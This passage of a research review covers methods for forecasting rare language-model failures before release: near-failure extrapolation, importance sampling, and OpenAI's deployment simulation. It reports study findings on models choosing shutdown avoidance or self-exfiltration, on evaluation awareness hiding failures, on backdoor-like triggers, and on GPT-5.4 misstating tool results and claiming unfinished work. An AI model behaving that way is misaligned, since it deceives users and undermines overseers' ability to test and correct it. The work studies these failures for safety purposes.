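It is also sensitive to the points it starts from. The forecast for the worst of a million prompts would fall from 0.065 to 0.013 if the 1-in-1,000 prompt in the example had a p about three times lower, and rise to 0.20 if its p were about three times higher. Between these two cases, the forecast of how often prompts exceed the 10 percent threshold would range from one in 170 million to one in 210,000. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

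### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts as the evaluation and 10,000 to 90,000 others to simulate deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

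They compared the line with a simpler baseline, called log-normal, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. It therefore predicts the worst prompts largely from typical ones. These are the average errors of both methods in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
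|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. The gap between the methods was widest for behavior frequency, where the baseline was typically wrong by a factor of several thousand. In these experiments, typical prompts were a poor guide to the worst ones, and nearly bad prompts were much better.

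If 72 percent of forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten or less and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Errors this large do little harm when both the forecast and the true probability are negligible, and the researchers were mostly forecasting the probability of one exact sentence, which was often minuscule. The average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02.

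A smaller experiment tested something closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts per substance and checked for a key piece of harmful information in any wording. They looked at cases where no evaluation prompt elicited the information more than half the time but at least one deployment prompt did. The forecast predicted this in 75 percent of these cases. Its average error in them was 0.16, compared with 0.57 for assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be only as bad as the worst evaluation prompt.

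They also forecast misaligned choices by a model that nobody was trying to misuse. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model when building a product such as a sales assistant. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own data elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

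This advantage was smaller in the most important case, when no system prompt in the evaluation had made the bad choice more likely than not. The errors there were 14 and 18 points. When the researchers averaged over sets of questions instead of forecasting each question separately, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

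These deployments were simulated with held-out samples from the same collection of prompts as the evaluation, and were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation. A model that receives a billion prompts a day gets a million times as many as a 1,000-prompt test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, because it means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic plot, but they did not have the resources to check.

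### Three sources of error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) mathematically divide the error in these forecasts into parts due to noise, curvature and missing kinds of input.

The forecast is noisy because the test prompts are a random sample. The riskiest of 1,000 test prompts might really be a 1-in-300 prompt or a 1-in-5,000 prompt, but the method always plots it at about 1 in 1,000. This noise is the same for every model relative to how steeply the model's worst scores rise. It usually pushes the forecast too high. When the deployment is 100 times larger than the test and the true pattern is exactly a straight line, the average forecast matches the worst case expected in a deployment about 4.6 times larger than the real one. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias, but the random scatter remains.

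Curvature means the true pattern bends. The forecast is too high if the worst scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. Many familiar distributions, including the bell curve, bend at least slightly. A developer could try to estimate the shape of the tail from the test results, but extreme results are scarce by definition. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* casts doubt on such estimates.

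The most dangerous errors come from kinds of input missing from the test. Suppose that in the earlier example, one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual combination of instructions that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, so the line would still forecast a worst case of 0.065. A million real prompts would include about ten, giving a true worst case of 0.5 and about five more failures than the line predicts. A more sophisticated curve wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no method can forecast a model's behavior on rare inputs from its behavior on common ones when the two have little to do with each other.

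A related error occurs when the test prompts are milder than the deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum set up a game in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the forecast's typical error rose from a factor of about 57 to a factor of about 5,000.

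### Forecasts for toxic prompts from real users

They designed the password game to make the forecast usually fail, so they also tried the method on prompts written by real people. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The 11 models came from two openly available families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the largest were about a hundred times the size of the smallest.

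For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where the underestimate was largest, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

This test was harder in one respect than those of Jones and colleagues, because its forecasts used only 44 test prompts. The ten highest scores were therefore nearly a quarter of the sample and hardly a tail. Jones and colleagues had found that their forecasts improved considerably as the evaluation grew from 100 prompts to 1,000. The behavior being forecast, opening an answer with an offensive word, was also unusually narrow and doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is harmful.

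But a larger test doesn't reliably fix the problem. In a separate analysis of a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast deployments ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000, and too high with 25,000. Several other scores computed from the same conversations, such as the length of the answer, gave forecasts that were too high. One likely reason is that some scores have a ceiling, and the straight line used to forecast them continues past it.

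An earlier summary of their work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described over-prediction as the typical case and noted that this is the safer error. The results on toxic prompts make it unwise to rely on forecasts being too high. A developer can't tell from the ten highest scores alone whether a forecast is too high or too low.

### Training a model to fail predictably

To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

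Making a model predictable doesn't necessarily make it safe. An early version of this training, which had no safeguard, improved the forecasts but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The forecasts improved partly because the model's behavior got worse, so the main method uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

With that restriction, the typical error in the password game fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2, measured on passwords not used in training. Training the model directly to keep the password secret lowered the worst-case risk about as much but improved the forecasts far less. The researchers also checked that the model hadn't learned to leak the password later in its answer, which the risk score would have missed. In a harder version of the game, a larger model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled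 answers before training and in none afterwards.

In the first attempts on real toxic prompts, forecasts became more accurate, but the models' ability to answer collapsed, and most of the replies the researchers inspected consisted of asterisks. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible avoided this. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the training had not used. The improvement was modest, though. The typical error, measured in powers of ten, fell by a little under half.

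The training needs large samples of the kinds of input that cause the worst failures, and a developer facing an unknown danger doesn't have them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training, and no trained model had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They recommend checking the model with measurements that the training never used, as with other training against a test. The method looks most useful for making many forecasts about a known type of failure and least useful for finding a new type.

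### Whether the worst cases continue the pattern

These forecasts depend on whether the worst prompts are more extreme versions of the nearly bad ones. That was plausibly true in Jones and colleagues' main experiment, where one AI model wrote all the prompts for a given substance from a single set of instructions. The prompts therefore differed mainly in wording and in the story around the request. Some were a little more persuasive than others, and a larger sample contained some that were even more persuasive.

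Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts in the dataset more than the model's behavior in any given situation. If so, the method's success on one set of prompts is only weak evidence that it will work on another, even for the same model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but it tested them under favorable conditions. Its 7,725 prompts were paraphrases of 309 requests, and the deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. If paraphrases of the same request fell into both sets, the test didn't include new kinds of input.

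In a public summary of their work, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. Such a prediction can fail in summer, when many lakes have a warm upper layer with a sudden drop in temperature below it, and measurements taken within that layer give little sign of the drop. Predictions about a language model could fail in the same way if its worst failures have a cause that its near-failures don't, such as a hidden trigger phrase or a long session in which the model acquires access that no test gave it.

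Testing on prompts that closely resemble real use doesn't rule this out. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. The difference can come entirely from a few prompts too rare to affect those measures.

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, its near-failures may disappear along with its failures. The ten highest scores would then be low, the line would forecast a safe deployment, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem. Nobody has tested the method on a model that behaves this way.

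Even where the pattern does continue, measuring p can require many samples. Testing 100 answers can't distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, since both will usually give zero failures. Evaluators can calculate p directly when the failure is an exact sentence, but not when an agent could sabotage a project in countless ways over several hours. Jones and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed, by making rare failures more common during testing and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

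These limits make a high forecast of failure more useful than a low one. If the line predicts that some prompt in the first week will make the model fail half the time, the developer has good reason to delay the release, even if the forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten. A low forecast, however, covers only the kinds of failure that the test prompts came close to causing.

A developer can check part of the assumption before release by forecasting the worst result among 100,000 test prompts from 1,000 of them, then running the rest. A large error would show that the line can't be trusted for that behavior, while a close match would support it only up to that scale. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic after release and updating the forecast as they rise. The forecast would then include new kinds of prompt as users send them, but if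 a failure is severe enough, a warning from the first such prompt could come too late.

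## Estimating rare failures by sampling them more often

Forecasts from near-failures depend on elicitation probabilities, which can be too small to measure by running the model repeatedly. *Importance sampling* deliberately samples the failure more often, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

### How the correction works

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in a million attempts. Researchers build a modified version that does so once in a hundred attempts, and sample from that instead. They weight each dangerous answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. They can calculate each of these probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive words.

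In the ideal case, the modification makes every dangerous answer exactly 10,000 times as likely, so each one has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 samples, about 100 answers will be dangerous. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 samples gives an estimated rate of one in a million. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from run to run, so the error is about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need 100 million answers to be as accurate.

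In practice, the weights are uneven. Suppose half of the original model's dangerous answers are written as stories and half as safety warnings. The modified version writes a dangerous story once in 100 samples, but a dangerous warning only once in 10,000. A run of 10,000 samples will contain about 100 stories, each with a weight of 1/20,000, and on average one warning, with a weight of 1/200, so one warning adds as much to the estimate as all the stories together. In 37 percent of runs no warning appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In 26 percent at least two appear and the estimate is too high by roughly 50 percent or more. With 100 stories and one warning, the estimate is only about as precise as one based on four equally weighted dangerous answers.

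The problem is worse if the modification doesn't make the warnings any more common. Then 99.5 percent of runs contain none, and the estimate is again half the true value. In the other 0.5 percent, a single warning with a weight of 1 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many runs is exactly right, but a developer who does one run will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. That run will also look excellent, with 100 dangerous answers of equal weight and an apparent error of 10 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't tell from the weights they observe whether they have missed a route to the failure.

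Keeping the weights even is especially hard for long answers. If the modification raises the probability of each word in one 200-word answer by 5 percent more than in another, the two answers' weights differ by a factor of about 17,000.

### From single words to whole answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started with the very simple case of how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next word. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as jumbled English words or pieces of Python code. The target words had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers established these by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

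Wu and Hilton's importance samplers changed the inputs rather than the model, favoring words that pushed the model toward the target. They beat both plain sampling and methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity without searching for failures, but accuracy varied a lot between kinds of input. The methods often returned an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target words. A developer who doesn't know any true probabilities couldn't make this adjustment. For the rarest words, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the "true" probabilities are uncertain by about half.

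Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling won't work. If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, even though the frequency of that output is easy to calculate. A secret trigger phrase would plausibly defeat importance sampling in the same way.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues moved to whole answers. They kept the prompt fixed and asked how often the randomness in a model's choice of words leads to a harmful answer. They gave 313 harmful requests, such as how to trick people into revealing their bank details, to five fairly small open models, and another model judged the answers. Asking only once was very misleading:

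| Model | Requests answered harmfully when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge evidently had a lower error rate than that on Olmo's answers, but importance sampling can't remove such mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer.

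To make harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues partly removed a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. They kept the modified version close to the original by blending the two models' predictions and by letting the original finish answers that the modified version had begun. Their estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested on two of the models with 20 leading questions each. It helped more with flattery, the rarer of the two.

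These checks don't cover very rare failures. The researchers treated the rate of harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples per request as the true rate, but ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. They also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers, where a developer would most need the method.

Some of their estimates are far too low for them to check. They put the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes at about one in eight million. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28 percent. Plain sampling confirmed that the most dangerous paraphrases produce harmful answers quickly, but nobody has confirmed the very low estimates, which would be too low if the sampler missed some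 of the ways the model can reach a harmful answer. Even if they are right, a low estimate for one prompt gives little reassurance that the model would rarely answer the same request worded differently.

Yang and colleagues did check much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original. They tested this method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish separately, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest type of event, the presence of particular words or word fragments, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling when the probability was below one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates for events this rare fell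 within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. This is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event. However, these events are much easier to define and detect than harm.

### Mixing in a less safe version

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they mix its word predictions with the original's in varying proportions instead of weighting its answers. They then measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share rises, so they extend the line to the pure original. If a mixture with 50 percent of the original complies 10 percent of the time and one with 60 percent complies 1 percent of the time, the extended line gives a rate of one in a million for the original.

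They tested this on Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. From 200 standard harmful requests, they selected those that the original never complied with in 100 attempts, then used 100,000 attempts to see which it complied with at least once. Their method distinguished these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts. It also beat importance sampling, though their version of importance sampling drew directly from the copy, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The thirtyfold reduction in attempts applies to ranking requests by risk, and doesn't show how close the estimated probabilities are to the true ones.

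A commenter on their work objected that the less safe version may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version uses "numbskull" all the time and "buffoon" almost never. Mixing in more of the less safe version reveals only the "numbskull" failures, so the line predicts about one insult in a million conversations, when the true rate is 11 in a million. The commenter suggested limiting how much more likely any word can be in the mixture than in the original, so that one kind of failure can't hide the others. Pernice and Aranguri liked the idea but thought it belonged more to importance sampling. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere, in which case taking more samples won't correct the forecast.

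### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Most of these methods need access to a model's internal workings or word probabilities, which outside researchers usually don't have for the leading commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RareTrap, which needs only the model's answers. It estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking the path to it into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities.

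One of the failures they studied was an answer that runs on to an extreme length, which wastes computing power. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. By making small random changes to those prompts, and accepting a change only if the answer stayed above the length that the 100 had reached, they built a new set of 1,000. They then kept the worst tenth again, and so on. These are the steps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, where the target was 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words):

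| Step | Length reached | Share of the current set that reached it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 tokens | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,022 tokens | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2,243 tokens | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 6,000 tokens | 23.3% | 0.000233 |

This took 3,700 runs of the model. Plain sampling with the same number of random prompts would find fewer than one such answer on average. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed a higher limit of 20,000 tokens for about 1.3 percent of prompts. Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models for excessive length and endless repetition. They compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases, and each time RareTrap's average over five runs fell within plain sampling's margin of error. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer failures.

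They also warn against reading these figures as failure rates in deployment, because users didn't write the prompts. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a random procedure picked from a small model's vocabulary. When they used a different model's vocabulary, the estimated rate of overlong answers for one Nemotron model fell from 54.5 percent to 0.9 percent. Claude's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the starting prompts, which also suggests that the prompts don't resemble ordinary traffic. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

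RareTrap also needs a scale on which answers can get gradually worse. Length is one such scale, but a failure such as an agent deleting a company's database either happens or doesn't. Yang and colleagues explain that the ideal scale would be the probability that a partly finished answer ends in failure, but calculating that probability means solving the original problem.

An imperfect guide to which answers will fail can still help. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a batch of half-written answers at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading toward failure and drop some of the rest. If an answer that represents 1 percent of the probability becomes ten copies, each copy represents 0.1 percent, so the total doesn't change. The original model writes all the text, and its internal activity determines which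 answers get copied. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased even with a bad guide, though a bad guide makes it noisier. As with the stories and warnings, an unbiased estimate can still be too low in nearly every run.

### How faithful the samplers are

Researchers had mostly tested their samplers on problems they chose themselves. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared many samplers on the same tasks in *PosteriorBench*. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from real users. These billion answers gave them fairly precise estimates of how often the model swore, used a Chinese character, mentioned goblins or did four other easily detected things. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, and measured how closely each sampler's examples matched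 the model's own answers that showed the behavior.

No method both used little compute and closely matched the model's real behavior. Instructing the model to show the behavior, or altering its internal activity, took little compute, but the match stopped improving even with more. Training the model on real examples eventually worked better, but finding those examples took up to millions of ordinary samples, and importance sampling is supposed to avoid the need for so many. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work was clearly more efficient.

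The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the mismatch. On one swearing task, the mismatch was 3.1 for a model trained on real examples and 25.1 for the best instruction. If both samplers produce swearing half the time, the trained one needs about 44 samples and the instructed one about 160 billion. Plain sampling would need about 1.8 million samples to get 100 examples of swearing. A sampler that produces the behavior often can therefore be far worse than plain sampling.

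Xun and colleagues then used the samplers to estimate the probabilities, with 960 samples each. The two best instruction methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Training on real examples reduced the typical error to a factor of about four at the largest budget. Samplers close enough to the truth to need fewer than 960 samples had a median error of about 7 percent. The rest mostly underestimated the probabilities.

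Altering internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did, met the minimum standard on 12 of the 21 tasks. Success depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. The method always worked for swearing and never for goblins. Angell and colleagues' good results may therefore be partly due to their choice of behavior, since a single pattern of internal activity controls much of a model's tendency to refuse.

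The comparison used a tiny model and mostly harmless behaviors, but a few harder tests gave no better results. The low-compute methods still gave poor estimates on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, two behaviors that only a judge model could detect, although neither was especially rare. Even when directly instructed to encourage suicide, the model did so less than 10 percent of the time.

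All of these experiments looked at single answers. In a long session with tools, small differences between the original and the modified model would accumulate over many more words, so the weights would probably be even more unequal. Researchers would also have to simulate realistic users and tools.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

A red team doesn't need weights, because it only has to find a failure. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red teaming concentrates on prompts that succeed, so it gives no estimate of probability. Suppose a red team tries 50,000 prompts, adjusting each one based on the result of the last, and ten of them cause a failure. The success rate of one in 5,000 measures how well the search works, and a better search would have a higher rate on the same model.

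Wu and Hilton show that any automated attack can become an importance sampler if researchers can calculate both how likely the attack was to try each prompt and how likely that prompt is in the situation they care about. Nobody can calculate the first probability for a human attacker.

Whether a developer needs a demonstration of a failure or an estimate of its frequency depends on the danger. A prompt that no ordinary user would ever type is still dangerous if an attacker can find it and post it online, so its frequency in ordinary use doesn't matter. For an agent that might delete the wrong files by accident, the developer needs to know how often this would happen, and a single demonstration is little help in estimating that.

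Even with a perfect estimate for each prompt, developers need to know how often users send that prompt to calculate a deployment failure rate. They can learn this from real conversations. Suppose one request in a million asks for something harmful, and the model complies with one in 10,000 of those. A billion requests a day would include 1,000 harmful ones and produce one failure every ten days on average. But if one of those 1,000 requests each day uses a wording that the model complies with 28 percent of the time, like the worst paraphrase that Angell and colleagues found, it alone adds about one failure every four days.

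## Forecasts compared with behavior after release

Once a model is in use, a developer can check whether its forecasts were right. Jones and colleagues checked theirs only against larger samples of prompts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared theirs with behavior after release, as in a predictive study of job applicants.

### How deployment simulation works

To forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation has five steps:

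1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader model check every reply for each tracked kind of misbehavior, following fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
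5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Each replay adds only one reply, so the simulated user never reacts to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven are types of content OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

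### What the researchers predicted in advance

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate was unchanged from GPT-5.2. The second was that their forecasts would be more accurate than those based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

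The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts, but only the first set shows what OpenAI could have known when it released the model. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made their own method look worse.

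These are the p-values at each stage, meaning the probability that chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one observed:

| Forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First set, filed before release | .64 | .13 |
| Revised set, filed before seeing outcomes | .20 | .006 |
| Revised set, with corrected baselines | .66 | .047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either baseline. The final analysis does not support the first hypothesis. It gives some support to the second, but Williams and colleagues don't count the .047 result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

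An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, so the third hypothesis held. This assumes that the auditor would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. Even then, a new kind just below that threshold could occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. The challenging prompts cover nine categories, so three releases give 27 cases for comparing the two methods. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of such changes.

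Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rate was still under 5 in 100,000 after the rise, but a test that every model passes can't detect an increase of any size.

A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it also matters how often predicted changes come true. In the same 27 cases, the simulation predicted 12 times that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those. This is still a good record, though the sample is small.

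The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves, which most evaluations can't do. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were about ten times larger. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs.

These are some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

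| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
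| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast is in the first row, where the simulation predicted the tripling of false reports about tools almost exactly. But 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, and 7 were too high.

### Whether common problems just stay common

A correlation of .91 is less impressive here than it would be in hiring, because it compares kinds of misbehavior whose real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. Anyone who knows that models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists can produce a high correlation.

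In the published data for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at .88, and last year's rates for GPT-5.2 correlate with the real rates at .87. Both have a median error of roughly a factor of 1.5. For this release, the high correlation is therefore almost no evidence that the simulation adds anything to GPT-5.2's rates.

A stricter test compares the changes that the simulation forecast with the changes that occurred. Across the 20 categories, the correlation between them is .39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.06 to .71. Without calculator hacking, it rises to .73. Both correlations are probably a little too high, because any error in GPT-5.2's measured rates affects both the forecast change and the real change.

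The researchers' own comparison leads to a similar conclusion. Their forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly less accurate on average. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but assuming no change is badly wrong in those categories by definition. Their scoring method also gives common misbehavior the most weight, so a few categories largely determined the result. The forecast for tool results improved the simulation's score a great deal, and the forecasts for invented facts and calculator hacking worsened it by about as much, or more.

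The simulation may still be useful. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. A developer most needs a forecast when a new model is very different from the old one, but that is also when old conversations are least likely to resemble new ones. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

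### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. They later found the behavior by running their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before the actual release.

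The audit's discovery of calculator hacking is encouraging, because nobody would have thought to write a test for it. But the behavior was fairly common and the researchers already knew it existed, so this one success is limited evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear with GPT-5.4. Instead, it became three times as common, about 21 times the predicted rate.

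To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time replaying its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in these conversations with its replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of the different conversations. Errors from the simulated environment and from the change in conversations can partly cancel out.

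The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users. They have since fixed this.

A developer can run part of this check before a release by using the current model to replay its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behavior, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI also now forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so if the simulation halves both rates, the ratio between them is still right. This doesn't help when a flaw affects one model more than the other, as a badly simulated browser might if only one model misuses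 it.

The same system card reports that OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that finding needs to be confirmed in real use.

Changes in how people use ChatGPT caused smaller errors, but those errors may be harder to fix. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks, so users did not cause all of this variation. Replaying only the most recent conversations might reduce the errors caused by changes in use.

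### What the comparison can't detect

The same grader scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing them hides any errors the grader made in both. Suppose a misbehavior doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000 replies, the simulation misses the increase, and the grader wrongly flags 95 harmless replies per 100,000 in both measurements. The forecast would be 100 per 100,000 and the measured rate 105, so the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate had doubled.

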